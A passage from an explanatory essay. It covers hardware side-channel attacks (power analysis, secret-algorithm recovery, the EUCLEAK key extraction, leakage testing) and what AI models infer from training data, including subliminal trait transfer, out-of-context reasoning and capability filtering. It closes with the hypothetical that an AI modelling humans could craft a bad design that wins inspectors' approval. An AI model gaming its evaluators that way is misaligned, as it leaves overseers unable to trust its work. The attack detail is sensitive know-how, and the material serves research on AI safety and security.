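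In differential power analysis, the attacker sorts the traces by a rule that Kocher and colleagues describe as an educated guess about some value inside the calculation. The attacker can use the measurements to test the guess, but not to come up with it. Beyond that guess, the attack requires fairly little. According to Nagpal, it needs many traces, varying inputs or outputs that the attacker knows, and an intermediate value that depends on only a few bits of the key.

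A profiled attack needs a similar device to study, but it can work on a single trace or without knowledge of the target's data, because the profile shows directly what each value looks like. The attacker combines traces by Bayes' rule. If p(K) is the current probability of a key guess and p(t | K) the probability of seeing trace t if that guess is right, the new probability is

p(K | t) = p(t | K) p(K) / Σ p(t | K′) p(K′),

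where the sum covers every possible guess K′. The result becomes the starting probability for the next trace. If each of 100 traces makes the right guess just 10% more likely relative to a wrong one, the ratio between them ends up at about 14,000 to 1.

Profiling also has practical limits. The traces in the DPA Contest each contained 20,003 measurements, so a full table relating the noise at each moment to the noise at every other would have about 400 million entries. Attackers therefore choose a few informative moments. They can reduce the work further by assuming that power depends only on Hamming weight, which means they need nine templates for a byte instead of 256. If the assumption is wrong, the attack loses some of the information in the traces.

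A good leakage model matters more than the choice of statistic. According to Doget and colleagues, Mangard and his co-authors showed that comparing averages, calculating correlations and matching templates are closely related when the attacker looks at one moment of each trace. Given the same leakage model and enough traces, the three methods perform about equally well.

Some attacks try to do without a leakage model. In mutual information analysis, the attacker groups the traces by the predicted value and calculates how much the groups reveal about the measured power, without assuming that power rises with the number of 1s. In *On the Optimality of Mutual Information Analysis for Discrete Leakages*, de Chérisey, Heuser and colleagues prove that this can be the best approach when profiling is impossible, but confirm that it works only if the prediction gives the same label to some different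 values.

In an attack on AES, if every S-box output has its own label, all traces with the same data byte fall into the same group, whatever key byte the attacker guesses. A different guess only renames the groups, so all 256 guesses get the same score. The attacker therefore has to merge some of the values, for example by Hamming weight or by keeping only a few of the bits, and choosing which to merge requires an assumption about the leak.

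### Attacks without known inputs

In a "blind" attack, the attacker knows neither the cipher's input nor its output. Linge, Dumas and Lambert-Lacroix described one in *Using the Joint Distributions of a Cryptographic Function in Side Channel Analysis* (2014). The attacker estimates the Hamming weights of the unknown data byte X and the S-box output S[X ⊕ K] from each trace, then counts how often each pair of weights occurs.

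How often each pair of weights occurs depends on the key. The only data byte with a weight of 0 is 00, for which the S-box output is S[K]. A data byte of weight 0 therefore always gives an output of weight 1 if K is 30 in hexadecimal, because S[30] is 04, and of weight 4 if K is 50, because S[50] is 53. The frequencies of the other pairs also vary with the key. The attacker calculates the expected frequencies for all 256 key bytes and picks the key byte that best matches the observed ones.

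Each weight alone reveals nothing about the key, because X and S[X ⊕ K] are each equally likely to take any value whatever the key is. As with two shares, the attacker has to combine two noisy measurements, so the number of traces needed grows with the square of the noise variance. The attacker must still know the S-box, find the two right moments in the trace and have a way to convert power into Hamming weights. The data must also follow a distribution the attacker can predict, for instance by being random.

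Sometimes an attacker needs to know only a little about the inputs. In *A First-Order DPA Attack Against AES in Counter Mode with Unknown Initial Counter*, Jaffe (2007) attacked counter mode, a common way of using AES that encrypts consecutive numbers. He needed to know only that each number was one more than the last. He treated the unknown starting number as if it were part of the key, and followed the calculation into later rounds until he could separate the two.

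### Recovering a secret algorithm

Side channels have also revealed parts of secret algorithms. Mobile phone operators could choose their own algorithm for authenticating SIM cards, and some kept theirs confidential. *Side-Channel Attack on Substitution Blocks* (Novak, 2003) showed how to use a card's power consumption to recover one of two secret substitution tables in such an algorithm.

His method depends on noticing when the card handles the same value twice. Two stretches of a trace look alike if the values are equal, even though the attacker can't tell what the values are. In a simplified version, suppose the card computes T[x] ⊕ u in one run and T[y] ⊕ v in another, where T is the secret table and the attacker knows x, y, u and v. If the results look the same, then

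T[x] ⊕ T[y] = u ⊕ v.

Each match gives one such equation. For a table with 256 one-byte entries, 255 independent equations determine the table up to one constant, and the attacker can try all 256 values of that constant. The attacker needs no leakage model, since the method only compares measurements from the same card.

Novak's attacker also had to know the secret key, the contents of the other table and how the algorithm combined the two tables. Clavier (2004), in *Side Channel Analysis for Reverse Engineering (SCARE)*, removed the first two requirements and recovered both tables and the key. He still had to choose the card's inputs and know the algorithm's overall structure, including that it used two tables and in what order. Rivain and Roche (2013), in *SCARE of Secret Ciphers with SPN Structures*, extended the approach to a broad family of ciphers built from rounds of substitution and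 mixing, like AES. The attacker has to know that the cipher belongs to this family but doesn't need its details.

An attacker can also try to recover the program a chip is running. Eisenbarth, Paar and Weghenkel, in *Building a Side Channel Based Disassembler* (2010), identified the instructions a small microcontroller was running from its power use. They first recorded the power use of each instruction on a chip they controlled. They then used statistics on which instructions tend to follow one another in ordinary programs, much as the keyboard attacks used letter pairs in English. They didn't know the program, but the chip's instruction set was public. If it had been secret too, they would have had no labelled recordings to compare the traces with.

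## How well do protections hold, and why are channels missed?

Designers can weaken a side channel's signal, add noise to it, stop it from depending on the secret, or use each secret so rarely that an attacker never collects enough measurements. Most serious products combine several of these protections because they fail under different conditions.

### What each kind of protection can promise

Shielding, filters and distance weaken the signal but don't remove it, so an attacker with a better receiver or an office next door may still be able to read it. Anderson explains in *Side Channels* that governments now sort equipment into zones by how far its usable emissions reach. The limit is 1 metre for Zone 0, and 20, 120 and 1,200 metres for Zones 1, 2 and 3. After activists eavesdropped on Dutch voting machines, the Dutch government required "Zone 1 - 12dB", which means emissions 12 decibels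 below the Zone 1 limit, or a quarter of the field strength. Far from a transmitter, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so such a machine should be safe from a listener 5 metres away instead of 20.

Random delays, irregular clocks and cover signals add noise, so the attacker has to take more measurements. This may be enough to make an attack impractical, but it won't stop someone who can keep measuring.

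Constant-time code, blinding and masking are meant to make the signal independent of the secret. If they succeed completely, taking more measurements doesn't help the attacker. But this holds only for the channels the designer considered. Constant-time code still leaked through clock frequency and through Apple's prefetcher, and security proofs for masking assume that the shares leak independently.

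Limiting how often a device uses a secret can help even against channels nobody has discovered. If one trace reveals at most 0.01 bits about a key and the device retires that key after 100 uses, an attacker gets at most one bit. This fails if a single trace reveals a lot, as in the attacks on RC4 and the electronic lock. Since version 4.1 of EMV, the international standard for payment cards, a card has authenticated each transaction with a new session key, made by encrypting a counter under a master key. The card still uses the master key for every transaction, on predictable inputs, so that encryption needs its own protection.

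Philips protected the software updates of millions of its Hue lamps with a single AES key. Anderson reports that in 2016 researchers recovered the key by power analysis and used it to build a worm that could jump from lamp to lamp by radio. They calculated that a city like Paris had enough lamps for the worm to keep spreading by itself.

### Testing for leaks

Testers can't try every possible attack, so they often check whether the traces depend on the data at all. In the usual test, the device processes one fixed input many times and random inputs many times, in both cases with the same key. The tester then compares the two sets of traces at every moment. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) gives the statistic as

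t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r),

where μ is the average measurement, σ² the variance and N the number of traces, for the fixed (f) and random (r) sets. By convention, the device fails if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any moment.

The result depends heavily on the number of traces. A variant of the test sorts traces by a value inside the calculation, as Kocher and colleagues did with their smartcard. Their two groups differed by 5 units on average, with a noise variance of about 104. With 2,000 traces in each group, t is about 15.5 and the card clearly fails, but with 100 in each, t would be about 3.5 and the card would probably pass.

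A pass means only that the test found no leak with those fixed inputs and that many traces, as *Rosita++* (2021) points out. The choice of fixed input can hide a leak. Suppose power depends on Hamming weight and the fixed input produces a byte with four 1s, which 70 of the 256 possible bytes have. Random bytes also average four 1s, so t stays near zero at that moment. A comparison of averages also can't detect a leak that changes only the spread of the measurements, which is how a masked device may leak. A failure gives little indication of whether anyone could exploit the leak, according to *Rosita* (2019).

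Testers can also get false alarms. For a single moment, the chance of exceeding 4.5 by luck is about 7 in a million, but a trace may contain 20,000 moments, and testers often check the results repeatedly while still recording. *The Price of Peeking* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measured the effect of repeated checks on recordings of a chip running ML-KEM. Real traces were sorted into two groups at random, so any alarm had to be false. False alarms occurred in 0.0% to 4.7% of trials with a single check at the end, and in 2.7% to 12.9% with repeated checks.

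They also tried a test that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on which group each trace belongs to. If the traces carry no information about the groups, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a leak. For weak leaks, this test needed about 1.7 to 2.4 times as many traces as a single check at a well-chosen time.

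According to the international standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), a high level of assurance is "not reachable" because the tests treat the device as a closed box and are meant to keep costs moderate. The tests also don't check for leaks while a key moves across the chip's internal wiring, where Camurati and colleagues detected one in their Bluetooth chip. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019) found "a number of grave issues" in the previous edition, which relied on the t-test alone to judge whether ciphers such as AES resist differential attacks.

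Makers of bank cards and passports usually go further and seek certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme. An independent laboratory with access to the source code looks for weaknesses, and a government agency such as Germany's BSI issues the certificate. The scheme grades the search for vulnerabilities from 1 to 5.

### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) showed that even this scheme can miss a basic timing flaw for years. He extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device people plug in to prove their identity when logging in to a website. The flaw was in the cryptographic library of Infineon, which made the device's chip.

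The YubiKey signs a challenge from the website with ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number k, called a nonce, and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where d is the private key, h a fingerprint of the message, r a number derived from k, and N a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns a single nonce can rearrange the formula to get the key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

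To find k⁻¹, Infineon's software used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainder. Take N = 31 and k = 7:

31 = 4 × 7 + 3

7 = 2 × 3 + 1

3 = 3 × 1 + 0

The quotients 4, 2 and 3 are enough to work back up from the last line and recover 7. Infineon's divisions took different amounts of time depending on the numbers, and a probe near the chip could pick up when each one began and ended. Roche could reconstruct the number from these timings, even though they didn't reveal every quotient directly.

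As partial protection, Infineon's chip multiplied k by a random blinding factor before inverting it, so the attack recovered only the product. But the factor was just 32 bits long, so a computer can try all 4.3 billion possibilities and check each resulting key against the public one.

The attacker needs the device for a few minutes and has to open its case, and the computation then takes between an hour and a day. Roche estimates that basic equipment costs about €10,000. Each website account has its own cryptographic key, so the attacker has to take separate measurements for each account, and often needs the victim's password too. Roche advises people to keep using affected security keys because they still protect against phishing, a much more common threat.

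The vulnerable library passed about 80 certification evaluations between 2010 and 2024. Roche's chart adds up to 77 certification reports, plus 27 smaller updates to existing certificates. In his summary, Roche describes all the evaluations as highest-level, but some, for security chips in computers, were at level 4 of 5. The evaluations covered fewer than 20 chip models, many of them certified several times, so fewer than 80 were fresh examinations. Still, several laboratories had the opportunity to notice that a highly sensitive operation took a variable amount of time.

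One reason they didn't may be that nobody had published an attack on this algorithm. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that described the algorithm as safe for this reason, while noting that the algorithm's steps depended on its inputs.

Roche told Infineon about the vulnerability in April 2024, and by late July the company had a patch that makes the blinding factor as long as the numbers it protects. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied his suspicion that all its security chips running the library were vulnerable. In a March 2025 talk, also called *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) reported that the company had still made no public statement. It had new versions of the library for its newer chips, but he knew of none for the oldest family, which includes the chip in the YubiKey. Most products can't receive a new library after sale.

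Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and finished in May 2024, but owners can't update older keys. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the severity as moderate, 4.9 out of 10. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI recertified three Infineon products with corrected software and was still analysing others. BSI also said that German identity documents don't use Infineon's chips and library together, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

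Other manufacturers had avoided the flaw. STMicroelectronics says its certified products invert the nonce in constant time with a different algorithm. But certification had missed a timing leak in one of its chips too. In 2019, researchers used the leak to extract ECDSA keys from the security chip, which had a Common Criteria certificate.

### Why designers miss channels

Many designers work from a model that leaves out time and physics. Anderson explains that the tools chip companies used before Spectre checked whether a processor gave the right answer, but not how long it took. Likewise, the one-time tape was unbreakable in theory, but the relays in the 131-B2 mixer leaked the message.

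Some protections create new leaks because closing one channel changes the signal in another. GnuPG's extra multiplications and the NSA's acoustic tiles both made a machine's sound easier to interpret.

Experts have also dismissed signals because they were faint. The Signal Corps doubted that the mixer's tiny spikes mattered, and the cipher agencies later forgot about them. Kocher, who had discovered several side channels, expected little from sound. In both cases the experts judged the signal by a single measurement and underestimated what an attacker could do by repeating or amplifying it.

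In other cases, people knew about the channel and decided it wasn't worth closing. Blinding slows OpenSSL slightly, and the developers left it off by default until Brumley and Boneh demonstrated their attack. Intel responded to some attacks on its protected memory areas by declaring them out of scope. Anderson expects that companies will never fix some flaws because the fixes would slow systems too much, take too much effort or be too expensive.

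All these explanations come from cases where something went wrong. Designers probably ignored many other faint signals without harm, and nobody wrote papers about those.

### How often do attackers use side channels?

Many repairs have held up well. In the First World War, armies stopped the enemy from overhearing their field telephones by using twisted pairs of wires, and by 1916 they had stopped using the ground as a return wire within 3,000 yards of the front. Blinding stopped the attacks on OpenSSL and GnuPG. Infineon used a blinding factor that was too short, and its patch still uses blinding.

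Published research makes side-channel attacks look more successful than they are, because researchers rarely publish failures. Roche, for example, first looked for a weakness in the main step of Infineon's signature, the multiplication on the elliptic curve, and found none. His first attack on the inversion also failed, and he gave up in the summer of 2023. If he hadn't returned to the project in 2024, there would have been no paper, and nobody would have counted Infineon's protections as a success. Intelligence agencies create the opposite bias by keeping their successful attacks secret.

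Most published attacks require the attacker to be close to the device or to run a program on it. Someone who can do that often has easier options, such as planting a microphone or installing malware. According to Anderson, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the main US targets for TEMPEST attacks were the diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York. Even there, the US used such attacks only against the handful of countries whose computers it couldn't infect with malware.

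The other documented cases also mostly involve governments. Besides the operations against the French and Egyptian embassies, Anderson mentions Soviet ships that listened to US military data in Guam from more than three miles offshore. Outside government, pay-television pirates seem to have known by the early 1990s that the current a smartcard draws reveals information.

In a survey of 88,000 Android apps, more than 12,000 had the means to get around the phone's restrictions through side channels or covert channels, but only 61 did so.

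NATO governments had spent billions on shielding, but Anderson writes that after the Cold War people began to realise that there had "usually been nobody listening". Governments then saved money by keeping their most sensitive data on the equipment furthest from the edge of the site and shielding only what they had to. The evidence for his view is fairly good but can't be complete, because a passive attack leaves no trace for the victim to find. He also thinks most side channels will remain of academic interest most of the time, but a few will cause serious damage, and it is hard to predict which.

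### Making leakage part of the specification

Instruction set specifications don't describe timing or caches, and researchers are trying to fill this gap with hardware-software leakage contracts. According to *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025), a contract specifies what information each instruction may leak through the processor's internal workings. A programmer can then keep secrets out of those leaks without knowing how the chip works inside.

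Let C(p, x) be everything the contract says program p may reveal when it runs on data x, and H(p, x) what an attacker can actually observe in the hardware. The processor keeps the contract if, for every program and every pair of inputs x and y,

C(p, x) = C(p, y) implies H(p, x) = H(p, y).

A contract is sound if any two runs that look the same under it also look the same to the attacker. A sound contract for the Raspberry Pi 2's processor, for instance, would have to list the numbers in a division among the things that leak. Kyber's programmers could then have seen that dividing secret numbers was unsafe. If the contract left division out, programmers who trusted it would write insecure code. A contract that listed every value as leaking would be sound but useless, because no program could then handle a secret safely.

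Writing a contract by hand is slow and error-prone, so the 2025 paper derives sound and precise contracts automatically from a processor's detailed circuit design. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) describes how to test designs against their contracts before manufacture, by running many generated programs and looking for differences that the contract doesn't allow. Such tests can find violations but can't rule them out. *Granite* (2026) presents a modular method for proving that a processor satisfies its contract. Researchers are still working on the underlying theory, as in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (October 2026).

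The two 2025 papers work with open-source processors, whose designs anyone can inspect. Intel, AMD and Apple keep their designs secret, so they would have to derive and publish the contracts themselves. The contracts also cover only what an attacker can learn from the processor's internal workings, such as its caches and timing. A chip could satisfy such a contract and still reveal a key through its power use, radio emissions or sound.

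## What have AI systems learned from data not meant to reveal it?

A neural network can learn things that the people who assembled its training data never meant to include. In the attacks described so far, the leak came from a device, as when a chip's power use revealed a network's weights, but here it is in the training data. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, so the network can learn any pattern that reduces them, even one that no human expert has noticed.

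Unlike a side-channel attack, training usually involves no attacker and no fixed secret such as a key, so there is no obvious way to measure how much has leaked. But the data processing inequality still applies, so a network can't learn a fact if its training data, taken together, carry no information about it. Anyone who wants to keep an AI ignorant of a subject, such as human beings, therefore needs to know how much apparently unrelated data reveal about it.

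### Sex and age from photographs of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Neural networks can also tell a patient's sex from these photographs, although *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that ophthalmologists do no better than guessing. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 12,026 others. The AUC for sex was 0.97, so given photographs of one random man and one random woman, the network would tell which was which 97% of the time. Its age estimates were off by an average of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age.

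The photographs carried much less information about some other traits. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the network's estimates of body-mass index were barely better than guessing the average.

To find the signal, the researchers mapped which parts of an image most influenced a set of simpler networks. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and those for age highlighted blood vessels. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a later network by Korot and colleagues that relied on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, and another by Munk and colleagues that relied on the optic disc. Korot's network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from its original source but only 78.6% of those from elsewhere, so some of what it had learned evidently didn't apply to other patients or cameras.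 *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind these predictions as elusive.

### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether neural networks could identify a patient's race from a medical scan, which radiologists widely assumed nobody could do. They trained the networks on hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one, and studied only Asian, Black and White patients because the other groups were too small or inconsistently recorded.

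The main network's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new X-rays from the same source, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from other sources. For mammograms it was 0.81. The researchers then checked whether known differences between the groups could explain the result:

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed diseases | 0.57–0.61 |
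| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray without its brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Complete chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |

None of these differences comes close to explaining the networks' performance. In one control, however, a network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Disease may therefore have contributed more than the table suggests, although the network also did well (0.94) on patients with no diagnosed disease.

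Degrading the images didn't remove the signal either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels, and the networks still did better than chance at 4 × 4. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but the network could still identify race. Blurring lowered the AUC more, to between 0.64 and 0.72.

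Gichoya and colleagues never found out which features revealed race, so they concluded that it may be impossible to make such systems "colorblind" by removing those features.

The result doesn't extend to every kind of scan. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays had reached an AUC of only 0.66, possibly because of how its network was trained. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports accurate predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart. Its predictions of race were much weaker and did not carry over well to other hospitals. The network seemed to predict race indirectly, from other characteristics that differ between the groups.

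In all these experiments, the researchers trained the network on images labelled with the patient's sex, age or race. This resembles a profiled attack, in which the attacker first records a device whose key they know. The results show that the images contain this information, but not that a network trained only to detect pneumonia would learn to recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that some diagnostic networks do, because earlier work had found that networks wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. Their own experiments didn't test this.

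### Working out a fact from scattered hints

A developer might try to keep a language model from learning a dangerous fact by deleting every document that states it, but other documents may still contain hints. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can combine such hints without labels that give away the answer.

Researchers chose five well-known cities, replaced their names with labels such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of each one's distance and direction from other cities. One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one. A second circle crosses the first at two points, and a third distance normally shows which is right. But each training document gave only one measurement, with some random error, and the researchers left out all known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the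 unknown one.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each unknown city, then asked it what City 50337 was. On average, it gave the right name, such as Paris, 56% of the time. When asked to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. It did this without writing out any reasoning, and with none of the distances in the prompt. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning, it essentially failed. They took this as evidence that the fine-tuned model had worked out the city during training.

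Another task used tosses of biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence, so a few documents could not reveal the answer. The models were poor at stating the bias, but they gave the right answer a higher probability often enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down a simple function such as *x* + 14, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They did badly, though better than chance, when the data mixed two functions without naming either. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to piece together a really dangerous fact this way.

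GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models, and Llama 3, an open model, succeeded at the one task they tried it on. Both GPT models are now far behind the best available, so these results probably understate what current models can do. Later experiments have found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models that learned to choose risky options and could then describe themselves as risky, although no training example used the word. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises another case, in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it behave in general as if it were in the nineteenth century.

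All these models started with a great deal of knowledge. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, and the experiment hid only the fact that City 50337 was Paris. A model with no training text about Paris could perhaps have learned where City 50337 was, but not its name or its food. Similarly, an attacker using power analysis needs the cipher's published S-box to make use of the traces.

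### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text that another, the teacher, has written. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that the student can acquire traits of the teacher that the text doesn't mention, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment, the researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362. They discard any answer that contains anything else, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about owls. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. A student trained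 on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

The teacher isn't trying to send anything, so this is closer to a side channel than to a covert channel. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain it. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, θ, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ as it acquires a trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

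ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. (This is the version for squared error.) To see whether the student is moving the same way as the teacher, multiply the two changes together, weight by weight, and add up the results:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|².

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's outputs have changed at all. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to changes in those weights, and this movement is no longer guaranteed.

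The theorem covers less than the experiments do. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theorem applies to a single step from the shared starting point, while real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the two models may stop moving in the same direction once the teacher has moved far from the start. The theorem also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher was only given an instruction.

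Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers instructions too. They found that telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal values. A student that imitates the teacher's output acquires a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the preference hardly passed on. The explanation also predicts that some preferences won't pass on. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector didn't change one model's stated preferences, and students of that model didn't come to prefer those animals.

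Researchers have disagreed about how general the effect is. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that uses fewer resources by restricting how the weights can change, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA. In November 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, by Feng, Springer and colleagues, showed that other ways of restricting the changes have the same effect. After training on about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named cats as its favourite 87% of the time under the tightest form of LoRA, but only 3% when all its weights could change freely. Unrestricted training also passed on the trait, but it took orders of magnitude more data. In these experiments, restricting the changes made the trait easier to pass on, although a developer might have hoped it would keep unwanted traits out.

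The original finding that teacher and student must start from the same weights also needs correcting. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models, mostly with 160 million weights, whose makers had varied one thing at a time. They counted how often a student developed a stronger preference than every comparison student whose teacher had no trait. By chance, this would seldom happen in more than about 4% of runs.

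| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every comparison | Typical increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

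A shared starting point makes transfer much stronger in these models, but transfer can happen without one. In a second family of models, the advantage of a shared start was smaller because even transfer between identical models was weaker, with a typical increase of 9.6 points.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the hidden signal lies in how often the teacher used each number. They made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In the 160-million-weight models, these lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists did, but in the second family they passed on only 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, so order evidently matters more in those models.

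A teacher model can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated output from a teacher with that skill. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student never trained on the teacher's text. The teacher only scored the student's own answers, yet a trait could still pass through the scores for some combinations of trait and student. Reading the training data is therefore a poor way to check for hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies them from the changes in the student's weights.

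### Removing a subject from the training data

Although models can pick up a lot from incidental signals, experiments suggest that deleting the documents about a subject from a model's training data works fairly well to keep it from learning that subject, at least for specialised knowledge in models of modest size.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering the training data to try to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list: 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones.

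The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. Measuring their remaining knowledge of the forbidden subject was harder because the options in the standard multiple-choice test contain clues to the answer. Always choosing the longest of the four scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never showed the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

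They also tried adding false documents about the subject, expecting this to reduce the models' knowledge further, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the concepts to use clues in the questions.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, January 2026) reported a more precise method, which filters individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents, because even small fragments can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose development Radford led, had picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. Radford and Rathi, who works at Anthropic, removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology.

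Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was only about a thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, but the largest was still tiny by current standards. That trend may not continue, because Treutlein and colleagues had found that the stronger of their two models was better at combining hints.

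Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that removed about 8% of the data and caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it removed was on the subject. If those rates apply to documents, the filter would miss roughly 70,000 relevant documents in a collection of 100 million. An alternative is to steer what the network learns about a subject into a designated part of it during training, then delete that part. This has worked even when the labels identified only half of the harmful examples. Several large developers have said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

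If anyone can download a model and train it further, the effects of filtering also have to survive that training. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out, which took some 17 hours on two graphics processors. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the other safeguards but didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge.

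But filtering did little to stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness could be useful when a model stays on its owner's servers. The owner could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users.

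## Can an AI be kept ignorant of people by restricting what it sees?

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a narrow subject with its own technical vocabulary. Some AI safety researchers have proposed leaving out much more, by training an AI on subjects such as physics or mathematics and teaching it nothing about people. Such a domain-restricted AI is meant to avoid human models, which are internal representations of how people think and behave.

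### The case for AI without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) mainly asked whether people could check an AI's work. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system. People first test it on made-up cities, and its designs look good. If the AI knows nothing about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good, because the AI couldn't have aimed for the inspectors' approval. An AI with a model of humans might have found a bad design that appeals to the inspectors. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

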